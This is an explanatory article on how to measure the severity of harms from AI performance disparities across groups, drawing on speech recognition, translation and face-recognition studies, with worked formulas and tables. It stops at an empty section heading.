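# Measuring how severe the harm is when an AI system works worse for some groups, and the use of perceived severity as a proxy

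## What is a harm from a performance disparity, and what does its severity mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often work less well for some groups of people than for others. Speech recognisers make more errors with speakers of some dialects, face-recognition systems fail more often on some faces, and language models perform worse on questions in non-standard varieties of English. Researchers call such a difference a performance disparity, and they have well-developed ways of measuring its size. The severity of the resulting harm is how bad it is for the people who suffer it. Severity is much harder to measure than the size of the disparity, so people deciding which disparities to examine or repair often rely on perceived severity as a proxy, or stand-in, for actual severity. Perceived severity is how bad someone judges a harm to be, whether or not that person suffers it.

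### From an error rate to a harm

Speech recognition gives a simple example. Engineers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate. They count the words that the system substituted (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in a correct transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A ten-word sentence transcribed with one wrong word and one missing word has a word error rate of 20%. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found average word error rates of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gaps in the same direction, with rates of 15% for white speakers and between 20% and 23% for African American, Yakama and ChicanX speakers. That study had only sixteen speakers, who read word lists,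 and it tested the systems in 2022. Vendors update these products continually, so both sets of figures may be out of date. But evaluations of OpenAI's large speech model Whisper still report a gap between groups, with higher accuracy for native than for non-native speakers, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026).

Both studies are disaggregated evaluations, which *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines as evaluations that assess and report performance separately for different groups of people. Separate reporting matters because the largest group dominates an average. If nine in ten of the test words in the 2020 study had come from white speakers, the overall word error rate would have been 20.6%, which would not have revealed the 35% rate for the other speakers. In a more extreme example from Barocas and colleagues,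 a system that is right on all 90 items from one group and wrong on all 10 items from another has an accuracy of 90%.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines harms from algorithmic systems as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world. By this definition, a higher error rate for one group is not a harm until the errors affect someone. For example, a person dictates a message, the system gets a word wrong, the person sends it without noticing, and the recipient acts on it. The paper quotes a user of voice technology whose message came out meaning the opposite of what the user intended and "cost somebody else a lot (of time)". Harm to people other than the user also counts. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) uses the term direct stakeholder for anyone who uses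 or operates a system and for anyone directly affected by another person's use of it.

A fairness-related harm is a loss or injury that people suffer because a system treats or serves their group worse, whatever the reason. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a widely used software package, defines unfairness by its impact on people, regardless of whether prejudice, limited data or a design choice caused it.

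*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses a term from safety engineering to distinguish a performance disparity from a harm. An uneven error rate is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, and the harm is what people then experience. Much of the literature treats the two as the same thing. Barocas and colleagues, for instance, list performance disparities as one type of fairness-related harm. This leaves out the step from disparity to harm, where severity becomes relevant. *Measuring What Matters* collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems from 257 papers, and only 53 of the measures concerned unequal quality of service. It found no case in the collection where researchers had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model, to a harm that users experienced.

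### Kinds of harm

Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five families, three of which had already become standard in the field. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from a group, as when a tool that ranks job applicants favours men's résumés. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays people. One example is an online advert that mentions arrests more often when someone searches for a name common among Black Americans. Quality-of-service harm falls on people for whom a system works less well, and Shelby and colleagues divide it into alienation, increased labour and the loss of a service or its benefits. A speaker who has to imitate another accent before a voice assistant responds has put in extra labour, and may well feel alienated besides. (The remaining families are interpersonal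 harms, such as stalking through connected devices, and harms to society at large, such as the spread of misinformation.)

Quality-of-service harm is the main concern here because it follows most directly from a performance disparity, but it can be hard to separate from allocative harm. If a speech recogniser garbles a recorded job application, the applicant has received poor service and may also lose the job, which is an allocative harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) distinguishes the two by timing, placing quality-of-service harm at the moment of the system's output, while allocative harm sometimes occurs only later. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, instead classifies unequal service as allocative harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how one can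 lead to the other as employers build language models into everyday work, since worse performance for dialect speakers can lower their wages. For judging severity, the label matters less than how far an assessor follows the consequences, because an assessor who considers only the applicant's immediate annoyance will rate the garbled application as trivial.

### The parts of severity

Severity has four parts: how much one person loses, how long the loss lasts, whether the person can recover from it, and whether small losses build up into a larger one. Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) give examples of each in *Designing for Harm Reduction*. They interviewed 16 multicultural users of voice assistants in Pittsburgh, all of whom had had bad experiences with the devices, so the interviews show which harms can happen but not how common they are.

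The size of the loss varied widely even among these 16 people. One participant said that being misunderstood left her mildly annoyed at best and somewhat alienated at worst. Another said it was dangerous when the assistant failed to understand while they were driving and didn't know the way.

The harms also varied in how long they lasted. A misheard command usually wastes a few seconds, but one family's problem went on for much longer. A grandmother's phone kept calling the wrong people, and her relatives pressed her to pronounce the commands properly. They found out on a later visit that she had been saying them correctly all along.

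Some losses are easy to fix, since the user can repeat the command. It is harder to undo what happened to one man who missed important meetings, and was blamed for it, because his assistant had entered them incorrectly in his calendar. Errors in medical dictation can be the most severe, because a patient may not recover from them. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* reports that medical dictation has higher error rates for accented speech and that the errors include wrong drug names and doses.

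The least obvious part of severity is that harms accumulate. A participant who used dictation to send bad news by text message described the failures as one "little thing after a little thing" and said "it builds up". Repeated failures can also change what a person loses. The man who missed meetings went back to a paper journal, so he lost the use of the calendar feature altogether, not just an entry in it.

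Size, duration and accumulation have no common unit, so the definition of severity does not settle whether a small irritation every day for five years is worse than a single frightening drive. Existing taxonomies do not settle it either. Shelby and colleagues, for example, state that the order of their categories is not prescriptive.

Severity is also separate from how many people a harm reaches and from how likely it is. If ten thousand people each lose ten seconds to a misheard command, they lose about 28 hours between them, and yet none of them has suffered a severe harm. A wrong dose is severe even if it happens once in a million prescriptions; its rarity may be a reason to deal with it later, but it is no reason to call it mild. A rough way to keep the quantities apart is to write

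total harm to a group = people exposed × errors per person × harm per error

where harm per error is the average loss that one error causes to a member of that group. A disaggregated evaluation informs the middle term. Severity belongs to the last one. The formula holds only as long as each error costs about the same, and accumulation breaks that assumption, because twenty failures that all fall on one person may do more damage than one failure each for twenty people.

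### Severity as a construct

The severity of a harm can't be observed directly, so researchers must infer it from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the social science term "construct" for such an abstraction, and "measurement model" for the set of assumptions that links it to the observations. The paper's introductory example is socioeconomic status. A researcher who uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status assumes that the two move together, but this assumption fails for a wealthy artist who earns little. For severity, the observations might be hours lost, money lost, answers to a questionnaire about distress, or ratings by people who read a description of the harm, and each choice brings its own assumptions.

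Some of these assumptions concern error. In the simplest model each measurement equals the true value plus an error:

measurement = true value + error

Averaging many measurements brings the result closer to the truth only if the errors scatter evenly around zero. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with heights on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so a larger sample of profiles would still give the wrong answer, and the error would differ by gender. Severity ratings can have the same problem if every rater comes from a group that rarely encounters the AI error being rated. Adding more of these raters makes the average more stable but no more accurate.

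A second limitation of ratings is that a scale of "mild", "moderate" and "severe" is ordinal, which means that its values have an order but no defined distances between them. Severe is worse than moderate, but the scale can't be used to tell whether it is twice as bad or fifty times as bad.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to. Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is always a matter of degree and that people must support claims about it with several kinds of evidence. They distinguish seven aspects of validity, four of which are most relevant to severity.

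A measure has content validity if it covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. A severity score that counted only money would leave out alienation. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, similarly criticize the use of word error rate to measure how well a transcript serves the speaker, because it counts replacing an ordinary word with a slur the same as replacing it with a harmless homophone.

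Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. This agreement is weak evidence that a measure is valid unless the other measures are sound. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Several such tools use arrests as a proxy for crimes, so their scores would probably agree while sharing the same flaw. Two surveys of bystanders could similarly agree about the severity of a harm because they share a flaw.

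To test predictive validity, a researcher checks whether the measure predicts something that should be related to the construct but was not used to compute the measure. For example, people whose harm scores as severe should be more likely to stop using the product. Predicted health-care costs failed a test of this kind as a measure of patients' need for care. Some American models use these predictions to select patients for extra care. Jacobs and Wallach recount how Obermeyer and colleagues checked one such model against patients' actual health and found that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Patients with poorer access to care have lower bills for the same illness. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

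Consequential validity concerns the effects of acting on a measurement. For example, when school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, some teachers narrowed their lessons to the test. Similarly, a team that repairs only the disparities it scores as severe will leave the low-scoring ones in place. If those scores are low because the raters know little about a group, the scoring adds to that group's disadvantage.

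### Why anyone needs to know

A team needs to consider severity because it cannot test every group in every use and repair every problem it finds. Five ethnic groups, three genders and four age bands make 60 combined groups, and ten uses of the product turn these into 600 cases, before counting accent, disability or language. The team cannot simply ignore the combined groups, because the worst failures may occur in them. Barocas and colleagues cite the Gender Shades study, in which three commercial systems that classify faces by gender had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall.

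Each case also needs enough data, and ready-made datasets contain too little where it is most needed. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one standard set of face images and 4.4% of another, so Gender Shades had to build its own. Barocas and colleagues judge that collecting new data directly from people is the most flexible approach, but so expensive that only well-funded teams may manage it. Teams therefore have to choose where to look first. The practitioners studied by Madaio and colleagues found this choice difficult, and various scoring methods are meant to make it more systematic. Teams can't base the choice on each group's error rate, because they don't have those rates until they run the test. They can only estimate how many people a failure would affect, how likely it is and how badly it would hurt them.

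## Why does the size of a performance gap not show how severe the harm is?

A team with an exact error rate for every group still would not know which disparity hurts people most, because an error rate only counts errors, and the harm depends on what happens after each one. That depends on the kind of error, what people use the output for, and whether anyone notices the error. It also depends on what it takes to fix the error, what happens if it isn't fixed, and how well the affected person can absorb the loss.

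### From error to harm

A patient tells an automated clinic line "there is some extra bleeding". If the recogniser drops the word "some", the word error rate for the sentence is 20%, one word in five. If it turns "is" into "isn't", the rate is also 20%, but the transcript now has the patient reporting the opposite. The bleeding example comes from *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), in which two clinicians compared 298 things that patients had said with faulty machine transcripts of them. The clinicians judged whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and if so whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. The average word error rate was about 50%, partly because the researchers had picked out some of the worst transcripts, but the most common label was still "no change".

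Word error rate matched these labels poorly. So did the other standard measures, although those that use a neural network to compare meanings did better than those that count matching words. A language model that the researchers tuned on the labels did much better, agreeing with the clinicians' final verdict in 90% of 50 test cases, so software may be able to sort errors by kind on a large scale. But the labels record only what a clinician would have understood, and nobody followed the patients to see whether they were harmed.

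The mix of errors can also differ between groups. Teleki and colleagues point to studies in which speech recognisers "hallucinated" (produced words that nobody had said) more often for people who stutter and people with aphasia, a language impairment. Some of the invented text was threatening or violent. These speakers get more errors, and a count of wrong words doesn't show that some of those errors are worse. There is also disagreement about what counts as an error. Many transcripts leave out repeated sounds, and the usual scoring treats the cleaned-up version as correct. People who stutter have asked for more control over this, and some feel that a fluent transcript erases part of who they are. In another study, however, people with aphasia preferred the cleanest version.

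The severity of the harm depends just as much on what people use the output for. Many systems flag people, and they can flag someone they should not (a false positive) or miss someone they should flag (a false negative). *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) repeats a rule from earlier work that the comparison should use false negatives where a flag brings help, such as a place in a care programme, and false positives where it brings punishment, because those are the errors that do the harm. A single error rate adds the two together. A fraud detector could have a 10% error rate for each of two groups, even if all the errors in one group were accusations against innocent people and all the errors in the other were missed fraudsters.

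The rule is a useful start, but someone still has to work out whom each error harms. *Fairness Theatre* (Kelly McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of software colleges use to find students at risk of dropping out, using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. There, a positive prediction means success, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. The system is assistive, yet its false positives do more harm than its false negatives, which is the opposite of the rule as worded. False negatives also do harm. A student who is doing well may take an unexpected flag as a sign that the college thinks she does not belong, and she uses up an appointment that someone else needed.

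The same software, with the same error rate, can cause more or less harm depending on how people use it. A face-recognition search returns candidates who resemble the person in a picture. If police treat a candidate as a lead and investigate further, a false match may waste only a few hours of their time. Joel McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) describes what can happen when officers instead treat the candidate as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026), by the same journalist, covers another case, in which a woman spent six months in jail after a false match. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota relied on the match without corroborating evidence. A test of the software's accuracy on different faces would give the same result however police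 used the matches.

The severity of the harm also depends on whether anyone notices the error. Any reader will notice a transcript that says "the patient takes fifteen kilograms of aspirin", but they may not notice "fifteen milligrams" in place of "fifty". The main outcome in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, a study of medical transcription, is the number of transcripts with at least one clinically significant error that changes the meaning in a way that is not obvious on inspection. Reviewers then grade each such error on a four-level scale, from low harm to death, based on what could plausibly happen if someone acted on it.

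If the user does notice an error, correcting it often takes little effort, but the effort grows quickly when the corrections fail too. Suppose a recogniser fails on 5% of attempts by one group and 15% by another, and each attempt is independent. Three failures in a row then happen about once in 8,000 requests for the first group and once in 300 for the second. A threefold gap in error rates becomes a 27-fold gap in these runs of failure, which are the errors most likely to make someone give up. In practice attempts are not independent, since a surname that the system cannot recognise will probably fail every time, so long runs of failure may be even more common.

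The same unrepaired error also harms some people more than others. A wrong calendar entry may amuse a senior manager but lead to disciplinary action against someone in the first month of a job. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that harms depend on the circumstances of the people affected, whereas standardised metrics are meant to be independent of context. That independence makes it possible to compare two systems by their error rates, but it also leaves much of what makes an error severe out of the comparison.

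### Two tools with the same gap

Two equal disparities can differ greatly in the severity of the harm they cause, as an example with invented numbers shows. A music player and a medical dictation tool each fail on 5% of requests from one group of speakers and 15% of requests from another. With either tool, the second group has 150 errors per 1,000 requests, 100 more than the first group. A disaggregated evaluation would show the same ten-percentage-point disparity for both tools.

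In the music player, users spend ten seconds on each extra error, stopping the wrong song and asking again. The 100 extra errors take about 17 minutes in all and have no further effect. In medical dictation, the clinicians catch 90 of the 100 extra errors and spend 30 seconds correcting each one, 45 minutes in all, but the other ten enter the medical record.

By repair time alone, the dictation disparity is 2.7 times as bad as the other, but that figure leaves out the ten errors that reach the record. Most of those may be harmless misspellings, and one may be a wrong dose. The harm from these errors can't be measured in minutes, and it falls on patients of any group rather than on the speakers. The result also depends heavily on the share of errors that clinicians catch, which is not part of the error rate. If they caught 99 of the 100, one error would reach the record instead of ten, and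 the disparity would still be ten points.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) examined 217 clinical notes at three stages. The error rate was 7.4% in the software's version, 0.4% after professional transcriptionists edited it, and 0.3% after physicians reviewed and signed it. Per 10,000 words, total errors fell from about 740 to 30, and clinically significant errors fell from about 42 to 2. The transcriptionists were slightly more likely to miss clinically significant errors than other errors, so the significant share of the remaining errors rose from 5.7% to 8.9% at that stage. The 2018 software is out of date, and the study's headline figures do not compare groups of speakers, but they show that people checking a tool's output can cut the number of serious errors more than twentyfold. If a clinic stopped using transcriptionists,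 the average error would become far more dangerous, but a test of the recogniser alone would show no change.

### More errors, and more harm per error

A little algebra separates what an error rate captures from what it leaves out. Let e be the number of errors per request and c the average harm per error, for two groups a and b. Group a then suffers harm of c_a e_a per request, and the gap in harm between the groups is

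c_a e_a − c_b e_b = (mean c)(e_a − e_b) + (mean e)(c_a − c_b)

where mean c is the average of c_a and c_b, and mean e is the average of e_a and e_b. The first term on the right is the part of the gap that comes from group a having more errors. The second is the part that comes from each error hurting group a more. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that the two sides are always equal.

With invented values of e_a = 0.15, e_b = 0.05, c_a = 3 and c_b = 2, the left side is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. On the right, the first term is 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.25 and the second is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. So somewhat over a quarter of the harm gap comes from the difference between c_a and c_b rather than from group a's higher error rate.

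An ordinary disparity metric includes only e_a − e_b. It omits mean c, so it could not be used to distinguish the music player from the dictation tool. It also omits c_a − c_b, so it can mislead even within a single product. Harm per error may be higher in group a because its members get a worse mix of errors, as with hallucinations for people who stutter, or because the same error harms them more. The table below shows possible results.

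| Invented case | e_a | e_b | c_a | c_b | Error gap | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| The team improves the system for group a | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The system gets worse for group b | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Group a has fewer but much worse errors | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

In the second and third rows, the disparity is gone, but group a is still worse off. The third row is a bad outcome because group b has lost and nobody in group a has gained, yet it gets the same perfect disparity score as the second. In the last row, the disparity metric identifies the wrong group as worse off.

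Something close to the third row can happen when engineers try to make a system fairer. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated reweighting, a common technique that gives some training examples more weight than others so that group membership and outcome are no longer linked in the training data. In one of their set-ups, a minority group making up a fifth of the population had a medical condition more often than the majority. The model at first missed a larger share of the majority's cases. Reweighting narrowed the gap from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the model missing more cases in the minority, 82 more for every 10,000 members.

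Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because the gains and losses roughly cancelled. In the paper's figures, the majority had about 21 fewer missed cases per 10,000 members and was four times as large as the minority. Whether the change did any good therefore depends on c_a and c_b, that is, on whether a missed case harms a member of the minority more than a member of the majority. The simulation has no values for these, and few real evaluations do.

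The formula requires c to be measured on more than an ordinal scale. Some proposed fairness metrics multiply errors by severity weights anyway, and their results are only as accurate as those weights.

### Why harm per error is hard to measure

Engineers can measure e quickly if they have a test set. To measure c, they would have to find out what happened to people because of an error, which requires knowing what would have happened without it. The applicant with the garbled recording might not have got the job anyway. This is why Metcalf and colleagues describe the assessment of impacts as "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor." Researchers can create the missing comparison for small harms, as they have in experiments with voice assistants and translation, but they can't ethically do so for severe harms, for example by assigning patients to receive a wrong dose.

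Many harms also appear late, or where the product does not record them. Teleki and colleagues cite a study in which readers of faulty transcripts thought less of the speaker and of what the speaker had said. The company that made the recogniser has no record of those opinions, and the speaker may never learn of them. Metcalf and colleagues give an example of delay from another field, in which regulators set permissible levels of lead exposure that later research linked to cognitive and behavioural effects in children.

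Product logs are also biased because the people who suffer most may stop using the product. Imagine 100 users who all make the same number of requests. The system fails 10% of the time for 80 of them and half the time for the other 20, so the average failure rate is 18%. If those 20 leave, the rate in next month's log falls to 10%, even though the system has not improved. These numbers are invented, but losing the worst-served users always biases the logged failure rate downward. The log also omits what those users lost by leaving.

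Comparing c_a with c_b also requires knowing who belongs to which group. A voice assistant's log may not record its users' dialects or disabilities, and collecting that information raises privacy problems. Test data also have gaps. Teleki and colleagues note that speech datasets often leave out the blocks, repetitions and drawn-out sounds that are common in stuttered speech. Missing data can even hide errors. Ionescu and colleagues discuss postpartum depression, for which American women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated. If a model wrongly predicts that one of these women is well and no doctor diagnoses her, the prediction will be counted as correct.

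Rare but grave harms are also hard to measure. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. These cases show that the harm is real, but they are far too few for a reliable estimate of how much more often it happens to one group than another, and the total leaves out any arrest that nobody traced to the software. Sampling does not help much. If one error in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, a researcher who follows up 1,000 errors has about a 90% chance of finding none. If none turn up, the estimate of c will be too low, perhaps by a great deal, because catastrophes may account for most of the average.

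Even someone with complete information about the harms would have no common unit for combining them. Suppose that, because of a disparity, one group lost 45 minutes, had two embarrassing conversations and faced a slightly higher risk of a wrong prescription. Someone who knew all this would still have to decide how severe these harms were together.

### When measured impacts hide harms

Because of these obstacles, organisations measure what they can. Metcalf and colleagues examine the consequences through the history of impact assessments, which are formal studies of what a project will do to its surroundings, ideally done for a body with the power to demand changes. They distinguish harms, which people experience, from "impacts", which are the quantities that the parties to an assessment have agreed to measure. For example, an environmental assessment predicts the level of pollutants in a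 river. It does not measure illness among people who drink the water, even though that illness is the reason for the assessment.

An impact is thus a proxy for harm, and an assessment can be complete on its own terms without mentioning the harm itself. The paper's starkest example is the 2018 assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar by the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility. It followed the accepted method and reported effects on a list of human rights, including the possibility that accounts spreading hate speech would stay online. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis that had prompted it, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. It used the word "genocide" twice, both times in passages about what Facebook had done or could do to help.

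A case closer to performance disparities is the scoring tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help screen reports of child abuse. The tool predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. These are actions by neighbours and officials, and they only partly reflect what happens to the child. If officials intervene more readily in poor families, the tool will predict that they will do so again, and it will appear accurate when its predictions are checked against the same records.

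A gap in error rates is an impact in this sense. It is standardised and easy to report, which makes it an attractive target. The available measures lean towards impacts of this kind. Of the 53 measures of unequal service that Rismani and colleagues collected, only five covered the interaction between users and the system's output, and none covered the whole system. Only 27% of all 791 measures in the collection came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. In speech recognition, Teleki and colleagues criticise public leaderboards that rank systems by a single average word error rate over many unrelated tests. They argue that developers then try to improve the average, which may not correspond to any real use.

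There is still a good case for the crude measures, because without an agreed number nobody could compare two systems or hold a company to a promise. Metcalf and colleagues accept that governance needs impacts of some kind. As an example of success, they describe the Gender Shades study, which published the error gaps of several companies' face-analysis systems. A follow-up found significantly less bias in those systems than in comparable ones that the first study had not examined, so publishing the gaps evidently put pressure on the companies. But the follow-up also measured the gap, so we can't tell from it how much harm the improvement prevented.

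Metcalf and colleagues want impacts to correspond to harms as closely as possible, but they see a circular problem, which they call the assessor's regress. To check that an assessment covers the right harms, assessors need to know what the harms are, but the assessment was meant to find that out. Metcalf and colleagues propose that engineers, social scientists, regulators and the people affected reach agreement in a forum that can require changes. This would probably bring in harms that a company on its own would overlook. But people can agree on how bad a harm is and still be wrong, so their agreement does not supply a value for c.

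## What have studies that measured the harm directly found?

A value for harm per error has to come from the people affected by the errors, but few researchers have sought it from them. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, searched the main archive of language-technology research for papers on gender in machine translation and kept 105. Only 24 of these involved people in measuring the bias. In 18 of them, people, often linguists, judged the system's output. Five surveyed people whom the errors might affect, and one described a project that the community helped to lead.

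Studies that measure the harm directly have looked at working time, money, psychological questionnaires, an audience's opinion of a speaker, and people's own accounts of living with failures. Each measure captures only part of the harm, and the findings differ on whether an error harms one group more than another.

### Time spent correcting translations

The English sentence "I am a friend" does not indicate the speaker's gender, but the Spanish translation must be either *soy amigo* (masculine) or *soy amiga* (feminine). Translation systems tend to use the masculine, so a woman who uses one to translate her own biography has to find and change the masculine forms. This extra work is a simple example of a quality-of-service harm.

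Savoldi and colleagues measured the harm with 88 participants who corrected output from Google Translate. For each sentence, one person corrected the translation to refer to a woman and another corrected the same translation to refer to a man, so the two tasks differed only in the required gender. Every participant made both kinds of correction, in varying order, and none knew the purpose of the study. The study used six samples of 250 English sentences, translated into Italian, Spanish or German. Professional translators corrected five of the samples, and Italian high-school students corrected the sixth.

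The researchers recorded editing time and edit rate (roughly the number of changes per 100 words). The table gives times in hours and minutes, with the feminine figure first in each pair.

| Sample of 250 sentences | Editing time (f / m) | Edit rate (f / m) | Sentences changed (f / m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear from the English | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.17 / 5.16 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, first-person talks | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.07 / 3.16 | 226 / 58 |
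| Italian, gender unclear | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.51 / 5.47 | 243 / 70 |
| Spanish, gender unclear | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.88 / 5.76 | 242 / 93 |
| German, gender unclear | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.62 / 2.54 | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, gender unclear, students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.18 / 1.79 | 242 / 38 |
| Average | 2:27 / 1:08 | 12.74 / 3.98 | 221 / 64 |

(The published table has 5.47 as the masculine edit rate for German, apparently a misprint that repeats the Italian figure. The table's own averages imply 2.54.)

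On average, the feminine versions took 79 minutes longer to edit per 250 sentences, or 19 seconds per sentence, and needed about three times as many edits. Even in the first sample, where the English text contained clues such as "she", the feminine versions took 36% longer. The students worked faster than the professionals because they changed little besides the gendered words, so their results are the closest measure of the extra work caused by the gender errors alone.

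These times probably overstate the relative gap. Sentences that participants left unchanged counted as zero seconds, although participants still had to read them, and most of these sentences were masculine. If reading each one took ten seconds, the averages would be about 2:32 and 1:39, a gap of 53 minutes instead of 79. The researchers also chose only sentences that required a choice of gender. Such sentences are common in biographies and CVs but less so in most other texts, where the average extra time per sentence would be lower.

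Dividing the total time in the table by the number of changed sentences gives a rough estimate of 40 seconds per sentence for the feminine versions and 64 seconds for the masculine ones. The feminine corrections were quicker on average, probably because changing a word ending takes less time than rewriting an awkward phrase. The feminine versions took longer overall only because many more sentences needed correcting.

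### What the extra work costs

Savoldi and colleagues then converted the effort into money. They took a full translation price of €0.09 per source word and an existing price scheme for correcting machine output. Under this scheme, the customer pays 35% of the full price if the edit rate is below 10 and 40% if it is between 10 and 20. For the three Italian samples that professionals corrected, the average edit rate was 4.60 for the masculine versions and 10.92 for the feminine ones. A text of 5,629 words, about the average length of these samples, would then cost:

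masculine: 5,629 × €0.0315 ≈ €177.3

feminine: 5,629 × €0.0360 ≈ €202.6

The customer who needs feminine forms pays about €25 (14%) more. Other translators charge a fixed rate per source word, regardless of how much they have to change. At 35% of the full price, both customers would then pay €177.3, and the translator would do about 71 minutes of extra editing in these samples for no extra pay. Savoldi and colleagues point out that poor pay may lead translators to make fewer corrections than the text needs. Some of the harm would then fall on the woman, whose published biography may describe her as a man.

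So the same errors can harm the customer, the translator or the person in the text, depending on a contract unrelated to the translation system. Price is also a coarse measure of the work. The feminine edit rate was 2.4 times the masculine one, but the price was only 14% higher. If the feminine rate had been 9.9 instead of 10.92, it would have fallen in the lower price bracket, and the prices would have been equal even though nearly all the extra work remained.

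The researchers also tested whether an automatic score could predict the extra effort, since this would be far cheaper than a study with 88 participants. They used BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation. They estimated gender bias by scoring the same output against a feminine and a masculine reference and taking the difference. Across sentences, this difference had a correlation of −0.19 with the difference in edits and −0.18 with the difference in time per word. The correlations are negative because a high BLEU score is good and a high edit rate is bad. The automatic score therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in extra edits. The correlation between the two human measures, edits and time, was 0.54.

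BLEU is a noisy measure for single sentences, which may explain part of this result. But COMET, a newer metric that usually matches human judgements of translation quality better, also correlated very weakly with the extra effort. Although these scores can still show that a system favours masculine forms, they are a poor guide to how much extra work this bias causes.

The study measured the labour of correcting texts and what it costs, which are only part of the harm. Participants corrected texts about other people, so the results do not include the irritation a woman feels when the software repeatedly refers to her as a man, or the effects of errors that people overlook. Savoldi and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for people who know the languages less well, since they may miss errors or need a dictionary to fix them. The figures also cover only one system, as it worked in 2024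 or earlier. The researchers left out chatbots such as ChatGPT, where users who know about the problem can specify which gender to use.

### Psychological effects of identical errors

Errors can also affect how people feel about themselves. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) examined whether the same errors affect Black and white users differently. A microaggression is a small everyday slight, intended or not, that conveys disrespect for someone's group. Earlier research had found that people of color can experience being misunderstood by white conversation partners, or being asked to repeat themselves, as a microaggression. The experiment tested whether a machine's misunderstandings have similar effects.

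The participants were 54 Black and 54 white Americans who used voice technology at least several times a week. In a video call, slides prompted them to ask a new voice assistant for things like the weather or a restaurant. The assistant was fake, and a researcher played prepared replies in a synthetic voice, so the errors did not depend on how anyone spoke. Out of 14 replies, a random half of the participants got one that was wrong (7.1%), and the others got five (35.7%). The errors were ordinary, such as playing Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's or setting a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

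Participants then filled in standard questionnaires about mood, self-consciousness and self-esteem, and rated the assistant. Black participants who got many errors gave the assistant an average rating of 4.46, compared with 5.30 from Black participants who got few, a difference of nearly one standard deviation (t(52) = 3.51, p < .01). If the errors had no effect, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. White participants gave slightly higher ratings with many errors than with few, 5.06 against 4.77, but this difference could easily be chance (t(52) = 1.30, p = .20).

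The other main outcomes followed a similar pattern. With more errors, Black participants were more self-conscious, were in a less positive mood, and had lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their social groups. White participants changed little, except that their individual self-esteem also fell, but significantly less. Wenzel and colleagues had predicted more negative emotions, especially anxiety, but they do not list these among the effects in their summary.

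They propose that a misunderstanding reminds Black users, who then take it personally, of stereotypes about how Black people speak, while white users face no such stereotype and can blame the machine. If this is right, the harm from each error depends partly on a person's past experiences talking to people and devices.

The experiment isolates the emotional reaction well because both groups experienced the same errors. But it leaves out much of what makes real failures tiresome. The researchers asked participants not to repeat a failed request, so they never had to try again in a different voice. They also lost nothing when the assistant failed. The exposure was short and the questionnaires came immediately afterwards, so the study can't show whether the effects lasted.

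Wenzel and colleagues based their 35.7% failure rate on the 35% word error rate that Koenecke and colleagues had found for Black speakers, but they applied it to whole replies. A recogniser that gets 35% of words wrong may fail on more or fewer than 35% of requests, depending on which words it gets wrong. The experiment therefore shows how people react to five failures in 14 requests, but it does not estimate the harm that any real product causes.

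### What an audience thinks of the speaker

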